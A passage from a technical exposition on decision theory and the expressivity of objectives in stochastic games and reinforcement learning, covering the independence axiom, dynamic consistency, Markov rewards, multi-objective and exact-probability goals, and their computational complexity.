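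Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, explains how Machina makes this reasoning general. Machina regards a risk that someone has already borne as consumed, which does not make it irrelevant. When the player reaches a choice, the original ranking still applies to complete distributions, including the branches that did not occur. If the player reached the choice with probability p, and C is the distribution over plays on the other branches, then

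continuation X is at least as good as continuation Y exactly when pX + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pY + (1 − p)C.

In the coin arena whose heads branch shows c, a player following this rule compares a probability of 1 with a probability of 1/2, and so does not show c after tails. The rule always preserves the original plan, because the player makes the same comparison mid-game as at the start.

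If an expected payoff can express the ranking, C cancels out and the player only has to compare expected payoffs from this point on. For other rankings, the player needs to know the probability of getting this far and what would have happened if play had gone elsewhere. The amount of this information a strategy must store depends on the arena.

### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi answered Diamond in 1975. According to Epstein and Segal, he denied that lotteries make social decisions fairer. He also argued that, even if chance had moral value, an official lottery would add nothing to the accidents of birth and life history, which he called "the great biological lottery produced by nature". One of his examples is a policy of randomly redistributing genes among people through genetic engineering. Few would think this second lottery fairer than leaving everyone with the genes they have.

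Epstein and Segal agree with Harsanyi about the genes but reject his conclusion. Viewed from before birth, the assignment of genes was already a coin toss. Another toss is then like the second toss for the treat, and may be undesirable under their rule for past risks. They think Harsanyi's examples look damaging only because he assumes that society evaluates each situation without regard to past risks.

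This answer works only if we know when to start counting chances. Epstein and Segal leave both the starting time and each person's initial weight open, and different starting times can give different verdicts. If the mother's children inherited unequal chances of getting treats, a fair toss today equalises their chances measured from today, but not from birth. A stochastic game's starting state formally fixes when counting begins, but whoever chooses where the game starts also decides which earlier chances count.

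### Hammond's consequentialist argument

Peter Hammond defends independence without any claim about fairness. He gave the full proof in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988), and restates it in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992). He considers a rule that prescribes acceptable choices at every decision point of a tree with choices and chance moves, and requires three things of it:

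- Unrestricted domain: the rule applies to every finite decision tree.
- Consistency in subtrees: the rule prescribes the same choices in a subtree whether the subtree stands alone or belongs to a larger tree.
- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same distributions over consequences available, the rule leads to the same distributions in both.

These conditions imply a total and transitive ranking that satisfies independence. We can see why by comparing three trees:

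1. The player chooses between A and B.
2. Chance gives C with probability 1 − t. With probability t, the player chooses between A and B.
3. The player chooses at the start between tA + (1 − t)C and tB + (1 − t)C.

Consistency in subtrees makes the choice between A and B the same in trees 1 and 2. Trees 2 and 3 offer the same two distributions, so consequentialism requires the rule to select the same ones in both. The player therefore chooses A over B exactly when they choose tA + (1 − t)C over tB + (1 − t)C, which is independence. Continuity is a further condition, and Hammond points out that without it, a lexicographic ranking can meet the other three.

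The exact-half goal cannot meet all three conditions. If the choice after tails is considered on its own, with no other way to randomise, showing c gives c probability 1 and not showing it gives c probability 0. These are equally bad, so both are acceptable. If the same choice follows the fair coin and the heads branch shows c, only not showing c is acceptable. The acceptable choices differ even though the subtree is the same, which violates consistency.

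Hammond calls consistency almost a tautology, because a player who reaches a decision point faces only the subtree from there. Machina's mother is a counterexample if her reason for refusing a second toss is good. If so, she should act differently after the first toss than in a new problem with one treat and two children, even though she has the same options. Hammond allows for one such case, in which an earlier resolution is ethically relevant. He wants the consequences to include the resolution and whether the decision-maker honoured it.

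A designer might also question the unrestricted domain. Hammond argues that a theory limited to some trees would fail on problems that could arise. This is a strong reason for a complete ethical theory to cover all trees, but a weaker one for a controller built for a single known arena. Limiting the domain doesn't help, though, if the arena contains a chance move like the one in tree 2.

### The charge of abandoning plans

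Critics often use plans to argue against these goals. Lotito describes Howard Raiffa's 1968 version. An urn contains 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball gives a fixed prize. A white ball gives a choice between $1 million for certain and a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. At 8:55 the player announces which option they will choose if the ball is white. At 9:00 the player draws a white ball, and at 9:05 has to choose.

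The economist Maurice Allais described preferences that many people share. If the prize for an orange ball is $1 million, they plan to take a certain million after a white ball, because gambling would put a guaranteed fortune at risk. If the orange prize is nothing, they plan to gamble after a white ball. But at 9:05, after a white ball, the orange prize is no longer available. A player who judges only the remaining options makes the same choice whatever the orange prize was, and so must break one of the two plans.

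In an example from Epstein and Segal, a government divides money differently if it reapplies its goal after a coin toss. Two people are to receive one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health adds 10 to a person's utility, one unit of money adds 2, and two units add 3. Welfare is the product of the two people's expected utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each has an expected utility of 7. Suppose person 1 wins the health. If the government recalculates welfare from this point, it would abandon the plan and give both units of money to person 2, because that yields 10 × 3 = 30, while an equal split yields 12 × 2 = 24.

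Under the rule for past risks, the government also counts the branch where person 2 won and the utilities were 2 and 12. Dividing the money equally then gives expected utilities of 7 and 7, with a product of 49. Giving both units to person 2 on the branch where person 1 won gives (10 + 2)/2 = 6 and (3 + 12)/2 = 7.5, with a product of only 45, so the government keeps the plan to divide the money equally.

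The conflict involves three principles:

- Forward-looking choice: a choice depends only on what can still happen.
- Reduction: plans have the same ranking as the distributions they produce.
- Plan-keeping: the player carries out the plan chosen at the start.

A player whose ranking breaks independence cannot satisfy all three in every tree. Bradley and Stefánsson call forward-looking choice "Consequentialism", which is a different use of the word from Hammond's. It corresponds to his consistency in subtrees, while his consequentialism covers reduction and plan-keeping together. The main positions are these:

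| Position | Forward-looking choice | Reduction | Plan-keeping | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Short-sighted player | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Sophisticated player | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Machina, Epstein and Segal | rejects | accepts | accepts | rejects |

A short-sighted player makes the best plan and drops it when something else looks better. In the coin arena, suppose player 1 can also randomise after tails. Player 1 treats that state as a new game and shows c with probability 1/2. If the heads branch shows c, the overall probability of c is then 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, instead of the 1/2 that the original plan would have achieved.

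A sophisticated player predicts this and considers only plans that the later self will carry out. Bradley and Stefánsson show that such a player can end up giving up a fair procedure. In their example, a decision-maker can give a good to person R, or toss a coin to decide between persons B and G, with a small loss to whichever of them receives it. Before the toss, the fair procedure looks better. Afterwards, giving the good to R avoids the loss, and the toss seems to have already provided the fairness. A sophisticated player foresees this and avoids breaking a plan by giving the good to R without tossing.

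Bradley and Stefánsson think the player should toss the coin and abide by the result. If a chance of the good is valuable in itself, B and G benefit from having that chance before the coin lands, and giving the good to R afterwards would destroy that benefit. The player therefore has a reason to keep to the plan besides having made it.

This defence does not extend to every ranking that breaks independence. Bradley and Stefánsson discuss people who prefer known chances to unknown ones. For example, an urn might hold 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or green in an unknown proportion. A bet on red has a known chance of one third. After learning that the ball is not green, the player knows only that the chance of red is at least one third. Bradley and Stefánsson find little reason to stick to an earlier plan in this case. They give up reduction instead, because a problem in which such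 news will arrive differs from one in which it won't.

Another form of the charge is that such players lose money. A money pump is a series of trades, each attractive to the player, that ends in a sure loss. Gustafsson (2022) defends each condition of expected utility theory with arguments of this kind. Machina's mother could be exploited this way if she forgot past tosses. She would pay a small fee to toss a coin instead of choosing a child, and once the coin had picked a winner, she would pay again for another toss. If she takes the first toss into account, she refuses to pay again.

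*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that if a player's ends include attitudes to uncertain prospects, then choices that look bad when we count only outcomes do not prove the player irrational. This applies to the exact-half goal, because a player with that goal cares about the probability of c and is indifferent to whether c appears in any particular play. Measuring the player's success by the play alone therefore uses a different goal from the player's own.

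The objection matters less for a controller that simply executes a strategy, because the strategy specifies a move for every history and the controller never has to decide whether to keep its plan. But if software recomputes the best strategy from the current state, it also needs the probabilities and results of the other branches. Without them, it will solve a different problem, as the short-sighted player does after tails.

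### Fairness as part of the outcome

The philosopher John Broome proposed a way to respect fairness and keep independence. In Diamond's example, receiving the good by favouritism and winning it in a fair toss are different outcomes, because only the first includes unfairness. We could assign a payoff of 1 to both outcomes after a fair toss and 0 to both outcomes without a toss. The fair toss then has an expected payoff of 1, while giving the good outright to either person has an expected payoff of 0.

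Independence still requires an equal mixture of the two unfair outcomes to be as good as either of them. But a fair toss does not produce that mixture, because it removes the unfairness from both outcomes. Broome therefore rejects Diamond's description of the outcomes and keeps independence. Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, similarly includes procedural fairness in the definition of a social state, which protects a Harsanyi-type welfare function from Diamond's objection.

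The drawback is that, without a limit on what an outcome may include, any ranking with a numerical score can be written as an expected payoff. Suppose we label every play with the whole distribution that produced it, and make its payoff the score of that distribution. The exact-half goal then becomes an expected payoff, as it did when the payoff could change with the strategy. The same is true of a pass mark or a tail average.

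If each play is labeled with the distribution that produced it, independence rules out almost nothing, because it applies to mixtures that cannot occur. Tossing a coin between two strategies creates a new distribution, so every play gets a new label. No strategy produces plays with two different labels, so independence never constrains the choice between strategies.

Hammond accepts this implication. He says consequentialism becomes a tautology if we keep widening what counts as a consequence, and has content only once we fix what counts. He would rather people argue about which consequences are ethically relevant. Broome counts two outcomes as different only if the difference justifies preferring one to the other. This gives independence some content again, but the dispute is then about what justifies a preference. A fair chance plausibly justifies one when two people have equal claims to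 a good. It is much harder to say why a warning light that came on should be a better outcome if its probability of coming on was 0.5 than if it was 0.51.

Stochastic games also have a practical limit. Colours belong to the moves of the arena, so they can record that a toss happened, but not the probability with which a player's own strategy chose an action. Suppose the mother's arena has a move coloured "fair toss", and the payoff is 1 if exactly one such move occurs and the winner gets the treat, and 0 otherwise. After the toss, giving the winner the treat yields 1 and tossing again yields 0, so she needs no information about the other branch. The payoff works because the designer knows that the coin is fair. If the arena had a coin of the same colour that landed heads nine times in ten, tossing it would yield the same payoff.

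## Other ways to write the objective

A designer who keeps a goal that no expected payoff can express needs another way to write it. Each option below can express every ranking that the previous one can, and some others.

1. A discounted sum of rewards for single steps, as in "collect as many 2s as possible, preferably early".
2. A payoff on whole plays, such as 1 if colour 1 appears exactly once and 0 otherwise.
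3. A function of one or several expected payoffs.
4. A real-valued score of the whole distribution, such as the chance that two independent runs produce the same play.
5. An arbitrary ranking of distributions, which may be lexicographic and have no real-valued score.

The exact-half goal belongs to option 3, since it depends only on the expected value of the indicator of "c appears". A designer can also write it as the requirement that c appears with probability at least one half and fails to appear with probability at least one half. The two probabilities add up to 1, so both bounds hold only when each is exactly one half.

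The score in option 4 shows why a function of a few expectations is not always enough. Suppose three plays have payoffs 0, 1 and 2. The expected payoff is 1 if each play has probability 1/3, and also if the plays with payoffs 0 and 2 each have probability 1/2. But two independent runs produce the same play with probability 1/3 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. Similarly, with any k payoffs and at least k + 2 plays, some shift away from equal probabilities leaves all k expectations unchanged, and every such shift makes the two runs more likely to match.

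### Rewards for single steps

Most of reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks such rewards can express. In their simplest version, a task is a set of acceptable strategies, all pure and memoryless. A reward expresses the task if all acceptable strategies have the same expected discounted sum of rewards from the starting state and all other strategies have a lower one.

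One task they prove inexpressible is to use each of two actions in exactly one of two states. Suppose the play alternates between a left and a right state whatever the player does, and each state offers actions a and b. Write ab for the strategy that plays a on the left and b on the right. The acceptable strategies are ab and ba. The value of a strategy is the sum of what it earns on the left and what it earns on the right, so

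value of ab + value of ba = value of aa + value of bb.

The total reward of ab and ba equals that of aa and bb, because each total includes the reward for a and for b in each state once. The task requires ab and ba to both earn more than aa and bb, which would make the first total larger, so no reward on individual actions can express it. A payoff on whole plays can express it by giving 1 to plays whose first two actions differ and 0 to the rest.

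Changing how the states are connected does not help. If one optimal strategy plays a in some state and another plays b there, both actions are optimal in that state, no matter how the player acts elsewhere. So any combination of optimal actions is also optimal.

The same equation rules out the more modest task "anything but bb" if the three acceptable strategies must have equal values. If they only need to have higher values than bb, a reward of 1 for a and 0 for b in both states expresses the task.

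Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. A strategy's value is the sum of the rewards for each state and action, weighted by how often the strategy collects them, with later visits discounted. Every comparison between two strategies is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The algorithm looks for rewards that maximize the gap in value between acceptable and unacceptable strategies, and if the largest gap is 0, the task is inexpressible. It runs in polynomial time because it needs to check only the unacceptable strategies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. A variant of the problem in which the rewards must come from a fixed finite list is NP-hard.

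Tasks that no reward can express are common. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable strategies for each setting of a small environment, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward, and the share that could be expressed fell as the strategies in a set became less alike. They also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who does not know the environment may therefore be unable to choose a reward, even if every candidate environment has one.

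*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the main result as if every finite environment had an inexpressible task, but the original theorem establishes this only for some environments. An environment with a single state has none, because a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the others expresses any set of acceptable strategies.

### Temporal γ-indifference

Bowling and colleagues identify the condition that separates step rewards from other payoffs. They work with distributions over finite histories and add a fifth condition to the four from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The condition, temporal γ-indifference, concerns what happens when the same step t comes before two different histories A and B. Each step t has a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1, and putting t in front must shrink the difference in value between A and B by exactly that factor:

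u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)).

A condition on rankings cannot mention the utility u, so Bowling and colleagues state it with mixtures. For γ(t) = 1/2, it requires the player to be indifferent between these two gambles:

- "t, then A" with probability 2/3, and B with probability 1/3.
- "t, then B" with probability 2/3, and A with probability 1/3.

Let t be a step with colour 1, A a single step with colour 2, and B a single step with colour 0. Under a discounted sum with factor 1/2, the history 1, 2 is worth 1 + 1 = 2 and the history 1, 0 is worth 1. The first gamble is worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 0 = 4/3, and the second is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3, so the condition holds.

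If γ(t) = 1, the weights are equal, so one of two histories will occur, each with probability 1/2. The player must not care which of them t delays, even if one is far better than the other.

Bowling and colleagues prove that a ranking meets all five conditions exactly when some reward r and discount γ give

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every step t and history h. One direction takes a single line. Set the utility of the empty history to 0 and let B be the empty history. The condition then reads u(t, then A) − u(t) = γ(t) × u(A), which is the required formula with r(t) = u(t).

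The discount may differ from step to step, which lets these rewards express more than a discounted sum with a constant factor. For the goal "c appears", a step with colour c has reward 1 and discount 0, so later rewards don't count. All other steps have reward 0 and discount 1. A history is then worth 1 if it contains c and 0 otherwise.

The goal "c appears exactly once" breaks the condition. On its own, a step with colour c is better than a step without it. After an earlier c, the step without c is better, because a second c makes the play fail the goal. A discount can shrink or remove a difference, but it cannot change its sign. If γ(t) may also exceed 1, the fifth condition is equivalent to requiring that putting the same step in front never changes the order of two continuations. The usual remedy is to record in the state whether c has already appeared, after which step rewards are enough.

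An expected discounted sum with a constant discount factor below 1 cannot always express even the objective "c appears". In a game with one state and two actions, coloured 1 and 0, a player can choose colour 1 with probability w at every step. Colour 1 then appears with probability 1 if w is positive and probability 0 if w = 0. The expected discounted sum is linear in w, so it cannot be constant for all positive w and lower at w = 0.

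### Seventeen formalisms

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 formalisms across all 289 ordered pairs. One formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of strategies that the other can. The environments are finite and have a single player, whose strategies must be memoryless but may be randomised.

Five formalisms in common use turn out to be incomparable. Each can produce a ranking that none of the other four can:

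- The long-run average reward, which ignores any finite beginning of a play.
- The probability that a formula of linear temporal logic is true. The formulas combine conditions such as "eventually a" and "always b". Each play makes a formula true or false, so in a deterministic environment this formalism cannot put three pure strategies in strict order.
- Reward machines, whose value changes continuously with the strategy's probabilities, so they cannot express goals with jumps like the one at w = 0.
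- Regularised rewards, which add a bonus or penalty for how random the strategy's choices are in each state.
- A function of one expected discounted sum, which can express pass marks.

The last of these is a restricted form of option 3, because the expectation has to come from step rewards. It and payoffs on plays can each express some goals that the other can't. Suppose a single state has three actions a, b and c, and the goal is for every action to occur at some point. A memoryless strategy achieves this with probability 1 if it gives all three actions positive probability, and with probability 0 otherwise. The payoff on plays that is 1 if a, b and c all occur and 0 otherwise expresses this ranking.

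No function of a single expected discounted sum can express this goal. A strategy that chooses all three actions with equal probability earns their average reward at each step. Whatever the rewards are, this average lies between the lowest and the highest, so some strategy that uses only two actions, one with the lowest reward and one with the highest, earns the same average. Both strategies then have the same expected discounted sum, and any function of that sum gives them the same value, even though only the first achieves the goal.

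The restriction matters less for functions applied before taking the expectation. Subramani and colleagues prove that a function of each play's discounted sum can express every payoff on plays, because the sum can encode the entire play. For example, with colours 0, 1 and 2 and a discount factor of 1/10, the sequence 1, 0, 2, 2, 2, … has the discounted sum 1.0222…, whose digits are the colours in order. A computer stores a limited number of digits, so it can recover only the beginning of a play this way.

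The comparison also shows that options 3 and 4 coincide for memoryless strategies if the designer can use a separate reward for every transition. The expected discounted sums then give how often each transition occurs. These frequencies determine what a memoryless strategy does in every state it can reach, and therefore the whole distribution over plays.

Suppose, for example, that player 2 always stays in the two-state arena and player 1 waits with probability w at every visit to s. With a discount factor of 1/2, the expected discounted number of waits is 4w/(3 − w). This equals 1/2 only when w = 1/3, which is also the only value of w at which colour 1 has probability 1/2. So among memoryless strategies in this arena, one expected discounted sum determines whether the exact-half goal is met.

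This fails once strategies have memory. Compare two strategies for player 1:

| Strategy | Discounted waits | Discounted attempts to cross | Probability of colour 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait with probability 3/5 every time | 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| toss a fair coin before the game, then always wait or always cross | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Each transition has the same discounted frequency under both strategies, so no function of expected discounted step rewards can distinguish them. The exact-half goal distinguishes them with a payoff that depends on the whole play. Subramani and colleagues point out that all their negative results carry over to strategies with memory, but some of their positive ones do not. Their ordering is therefore only partly reliable for the games where memory matters most.

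They conclude that no formalism is both highly expressive and easy to optimise. Abel and Ho describe the same trade-off with an analogy from linguistics, in which rewards are the syntax of a goal and the ranking of strategies is its meaning, so two different rewards can express the same ranking. They list what each goal language can express and what kind of computation it supports, but mark the computation as unknown for one entry, being satisfied with any good enough result. The list is coarse, since it places the long-run average above Markov rewards in expressive power, although Subramani and colleagues prove that each can express rankings that the other cannot.

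### Several expectations at once

Many practical goals set limits on some expectations while maximising another. Suppose a delivery robot has three options each day:

| Option | Earnings | Change in battery charge |
|---|---|---|
| fast route | 10 | −1 |
| slow route | 1 | 0 |
| recharge | 0 | +1 |

The goal is to maximise expected earnings, provided that the expected change in charge is not negative. The slow route is better than the fast route because the fast route breaks this limit. But if we combine each route with recharging, with a 50% chance of either, both mixtures respect the limit, and the one with the fast route is better because it earns 5 on average, compared with 0.5 for the one with the slow route. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and another in which such a goal violates continuity.

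More expressive objectives require more complex strategies. The best pure choice earns 1, while tossing a fair coin between the fast route and recharging earns 5 on average. The added complexity is usually manageable for a single player, and algorithms exist for Boolean combinations of bounds on the probabilities of temporal-logic formulas. The problem becomes much harder when there is an opponent.

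Chen, Forejt and colleagues (2013), in *On Stochastic Games with Multiple Objectives*, study two-player games in which player 1 must meet a combination of bounds on expected total rewards, whatever player 2 does. In one example, a system must either use at most 10 units of energy on average and succeed with probability at least 70%, or use at most 50 units on average and succeed with probability at least 99%. The bounds can also apply to the probability of reaching a set of states, so the two-bound version of the exact-half goal fits this framework. Even with two bounds joined by "and", sometimes neither player has a winning strategy.

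If the game is certain to end, we can approximate what player 1 can guarantee by working backwards from the final states, as in ordinary dynamic programming. The difference is that each state has a set of achievable vectors instead of a single value. For the exact-half goal, a vector consists of the probability that c appears and the probability that it does not. A final state with c has the pair (1, 0), and one without c has (0, 1). Since the bounds are minimums, all smaller pairs count as achievable too. A choice between these two final states then gives:

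- Player 1 chooses: every pair (p, 1 − p) is achievable by randomising, including (1/2, 1/2).
- Player 2 chooses: player 1 can guarantee only (0, 0).
- A fair coin decides: player 1 gets (1/2, 1/2) without doing anything.

In larger games, the algorithm takes all mixtures of the successors' sets at player 1's states, their intersection at player 2's states, and their weighted sum at chance states. The result is an approximation that can be as accurate as the designer likes. Because the two probabilities add up to 1, the pair (1/2, 1/2) always lies on the edge of what is possible. An approximation can therefore show that the exact-half goal cannot be achieved, but it cannot confirm that player 1 achieves it.

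Winning may also require infinite memory. In one of Chen and colleagues' games, every play ends at target 1, 2 or 3, and player 1 must reach each target with probability at least 1/3. The three probabilities add up to 1, so each must be exactly 1/3. The game proceeds in rounds:

- In odd rounds, the play passes to player 1 with probability 1/2. Player 1 chooses between target 1 and a lottery that leads to target 2 with probability 1/4 and to target 3 with probability 3/4.
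- In even rounds, the play again passes to player 1 with probability 1/2. Player 1 chooses between target 2 and a lottery that leads to target 1 or target 3 with equal probability.
- Whenever the play does not pass to player 1, player 2 either moves on to the next round or checks. A check leads to the target of that round (1 or 2) with probability 1/3, and otherwise lets player 1 choose between the other two.

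Suppose player 2 might check in round 1. The check sends exactly 1/3 of the remaining plays to target 1, so player 1 must have sent exactly 1/3 of the others there. Player 1 therefore picks target 1 with probability 1/3 and the lottery with probability 2/3.

Suppose player 2 waits and might check in round 2. By then, the play has ended with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, so target 2 must have received 1/4. The lottery in round 1 supplied 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The remaining 1/6 must come from the 1/4 of plays that player 1 decides in round 2, so player 1 must pick target 2 with probability 2/3.

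This takes plays away from target 1, and player 1 has to make up for it in round 3. The probabilities of choosing the round's own target continue as 1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 5/6, 5/6, 11/12 and so on. A strategy with finite memory can use only finitely many probabilities, so it must deviate from this sequence at some point, and player 2 can check there.

Chen and colleagues use similar rounds to simulate a computer with two counters. Player 1 stores a counter's value k as the probability 2/(3 × 2ᵏ), and the exact targets force player 1 to halve this probability whenever the counter goes up by one. No algorithm can decide whether such a computer ever halts, so none can decide whether player 1 has a pure winning strategy. The proof does not cover randomised strategies, but they show that the problem for those is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of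 memory.

Bounds joined only by "or" are much easier to handle. If player 1 can guarantee that at least one bound holds, a pure memoryless strategy is enough, and deciding whether such a strategy exists is NP-complete. This is because some weighted sum of the rewards reduces the problem to one with a single expected payoff.

### Certain and possible events

Some specifications require only that an event be certain (probability 1) or possible (positive probability). No expected payoff can express even these requirements if we grade them only as pass or fail. A play with c passes the test "c is certain" and a play without c fails it, but if we mix each with another play that lacks c, both mixtures fail. This doesn't matter for finding a strategy, because a player who maximises the probability of c will make c certain whenever that is possible.

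Combinations are harder, as Graf, Lin and Majumdar (2026), in *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, show for two-player games. Their events are reaching a set of states and never leaving one. The difficulty depends on how the designer combines the requirements:

| Combination | Does one player always win? | Deciding whether player 1 wins |
|---|---|---|
| only "and", or only "or" | yes | PSPACE-complete |
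| "and" and "or", all events certain | yes | PSPACE-complete |
| "and" and "or", all events possible | yes | PSPACE-complete |
| "and" and "or", both certain and possible events | no | NEXPTIME-hard |

A goal that requires several events to be certain can be written as a goal that requires one, because the events are each certain exactly when it is certain that they all happen. If player 1 has a separate strategy to make each of several events possible, picking one of these strategies at random makes each event possible.

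With an objective like the one in the last row, it can happen that neither player has a winning strategy. In one small game, player 1 either stops or passes, and after a pass player 2 goes left or right. Player 1 wins if the play is certain to go left, or if stopping and going right are both possible. If player 1 always passes, player 2 can go right with positive probability, and player 1 loses because stopping is impossible. If player 1 sometimes stops, player 2 can always go left, and player 1 loses because left isn't certain and right is impossible. So player 1 has no winning strategy. Player 2 has none either, because player 1 can beat a player 2 who always goes left by always passing, and one who sometimes goes right by sometimes stopping.

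Specifications of the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, the system meets its guarantees" often produce such mixed combinations. Graf and colleagues show that whenever player 1 can win, exponential memory is enough, provided the combination includes no requirement to stay in a set forever with positive probability. Deciding whether player 1 can win is then NEXPTIME-complete. They leave open whether any algorithm can decide this when such requirements are included.

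### Conditions on later probabilities

All bounds so far apply at the start of the game. A branching-time logic such as probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) also allows conditions on probabilities later in a play. For example, a designer can require that play is certain to reach a state from which the alarm sounds with probability exactly one half. These conditions can be nested to any depth.

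Such a goal need not be a ranking of distributions over colour sequences. As with nested entropic risk, it can depend on when chance settles a later colour. Suppose the third colour is 0 or 1 with equal probability and all others are 0. The condition "after the first move, colour 1 will appear with probability exactly one half" holds if chance settles the third colour during the second move, but not if chance settles it during the first. PCTL therefore falls outside the five options.

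In *Stochastic Games with Branching-Time Winning Objectives* (2006), Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide whether a player has a winning strategy for such goals, even without an opponent. Their proof needs only four kinds of condition: that something eventually happens with probability 1, with positive probability or with probability exactly 5/8, and that something always holds with probability 1. The difficulty again comes from exact probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Without the 5/8 condition, the problem is decidable, though still EXPTIME-complete, and finite memory is enough to win.

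### Many plays at the same step

Synchronisation objectives compare all plays at the same step. They require the probability of being in a target set to reach 1, or come arbitrarily close to it, at some step, at infinitely many steps, at every step, or at every step from some point on. A designer might want this for a large group of identical devices that follow the same strategy and should all be ready at the same time.

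Getting plays into the target at the same step is much harder than getting each of them to visit it at some point. In the two-state arena, suppose player 1 always crosses and player 2 always returns. A play then visits t infinitely often with probability 1. But the probability of being in t after 1, 2, 3, … steps is 1/2, 1/4, 3/8, …, so at most half of the plays are in t at any one step.

The probability of a colour at one given step is an expected payoff, but the highest such probability over all steps is not. The sequences 2, 0, 0, 0, … and 0, 2, 0, 0, … each have colour 2 at some step with probability 1, but in their equal mixture no step has colour 2 with probability above 1/2. Synchronisation therefore fails the tie test. It belongs with the real-valued scores because it depends on infinitely many expectations.

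Laurent Doyen (2023), in *Stochastic Games with Synchronization Objectives*, shows that deciding these games is PSPACE-complete when the probability must gather in the target states once or infinitely often. It takes polynomial time when the probability must be there always, or always from some point on. The same bounds hold for a single player, but with an opponent, it can happen that neither player has a winning strategy, and a winning strategy may need infinite memory.

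Asking for an exact probability again makes the problem harder. In *Reachability Problems for Markov Chains*, Akshay, Antonopoulos and colleagues (2015) consider an arena where no player has any choices and ask whether the probability of being in a given state is ever exactly r. They prove that this is at least as hard as the Skolem problem, a famous question in number theory about whether a sequence defined by a linear recurrence ever reaches zero.

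### Dynamic programming with whole distributions

Ordinary dynamic programming stores one number for each state, the expected payoff from there on. Distributional dynamic programming stores the whole distribution of the future discounted reward, but it still cannot optimise every score of that distribution. It builds the best strategy from the best continuations, which does not work for many scores.

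Suppose a player wants to maximise the tail average, the mean of the worst half of outcomes. The first reward is 0 or 4 with equal probability. The player then chooses between a safe reward of 1 and a gamble that pays 0 or 4 with equal probability. After a first reward of 0, the safe choice considered alone has a tail average of 1, while the gamble has a tail average of 0. But if the player gambles after 0 and plays safe after 4, the total is 0 or 4 with probability 1/4 each, and 5 with probability 1/2. The tail average of the total is then 2, compared with 1 if the player always plays safe.

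Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, solve such problems by adding a "stock" to the state, a record of the rewards so far. For the tail average, the method also uses a cutoff η. If X is the total reward, the tail average is the largest expected value, over all η, of the payoff

η − 2 × max(η − X, 0).

With η fixed, this is an ordinary payoff, and dynamic programming can maximise it if the state includes the rewards collected so far. In the example, suppose η = 4 and the first reward is 0. Playing safe then gives 4 − 2 × 3 = −2, while the gamble gives −4 or 4, which averages 0, so the player should gamble. The player repeats the calculation for other values of η and keeps the best one. This search and the larger set of states add computation.

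The method can also handle goals such as keeping a total reward in a given range, which Abel and Ho mention as an example. This goal is an expected payoff when the state includes the stock, so much of the method's gain is over step rewards, not over payoffs on plays. Ávila Pires and colleagues also require the property that Bouyer and colleagues call "mixing is useless". The exact-half goal lacks this property, so storing whole distributions doesn't make it solvable by this method.

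### From goal to formalism

The cheapest suitable formalism is usually the best choice, and adding memory to the state often makes a cheaper one suitable.

| Goal | How to write it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Collect rewards, preferably early | Discounted step rewards | Lowest; pure memoryless strategies are enough |
| Make c appear exactly once | Payoff on plays, or step rewards with memory in the state | More states |
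| Improve the worst outcomes | Payoffs with a cutoff, and a record of past rewards | More states and a search over cutoffs |
| Maximise one expectation within limits on others | Function of several expectations | Randomised strategies |
| Make c appear with probability exactly one half | Function of one expectation, or two bounds | No payoff; against an opponent, possibly no winner |
| Meet several bounds against an opponent | Bounds joined by "and" | Possibly infinite memory; undecidable for pure strategies |
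| Make some events certain and others possible | Conditions with probability 1 or above 0 | PSPACE-complete for simple combinations, NEXPTIME-hard in general |
| Bring all plays to a target at the same step | Synchronisation objective | Polynomial time or PSPACE-complete; possibly no winner |
| Put safety before everything else | Lexicographic list of expectations | No real-valued score |
| Control probabilities later in the play | PCTL | Undecidable even for a single player, if exact probabilities are allowed |

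## Attaining an exact probability, alone and against an opponent

A player who faces only chance can attain exactly any expected payoff between the lowest and highest possible. Against an opponent who wants any other value, the player can no longer always do this, and in some arenas neither player has a winning strategy. Most of the results come from Chen and colleagues, who call the players Preciser and Spoiler; here they are player 1 and player 2.

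### Playing alone

Let l and h be the lowest and highest probabilities of colour c that player 1 can achieve. To hit a target x between them, player 1 tosses a biased coin before the game. With probability

(h − x) / (h − l)

player 1 follows the strategy that minimises the probability of c, and otherwise the one that maximises it. If l = 0.1, h = 0.7 and x = 0.5, the minimising strategy gets weight 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 and the maximising one gets 2/3. The result is 1/3 × 0.1 + 2/3 × 0.7 = 0.5. If l = h, every strategy gives the same value and there is nothing to mix.

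When the two strategies are memoryless, the mixture needs one bit of memory to record the coin toss. Player 1 sometimes cannot attain the target probability without this bit. In the arena with one state and two actions, coloured 1 and 0, colour 1 appears with probability 0 or 1 under every memoryless strategy. With the bit, player 1 can toss a fair coin once and then always play 1 or always play 0, so that colour 1 appears with probability one half.

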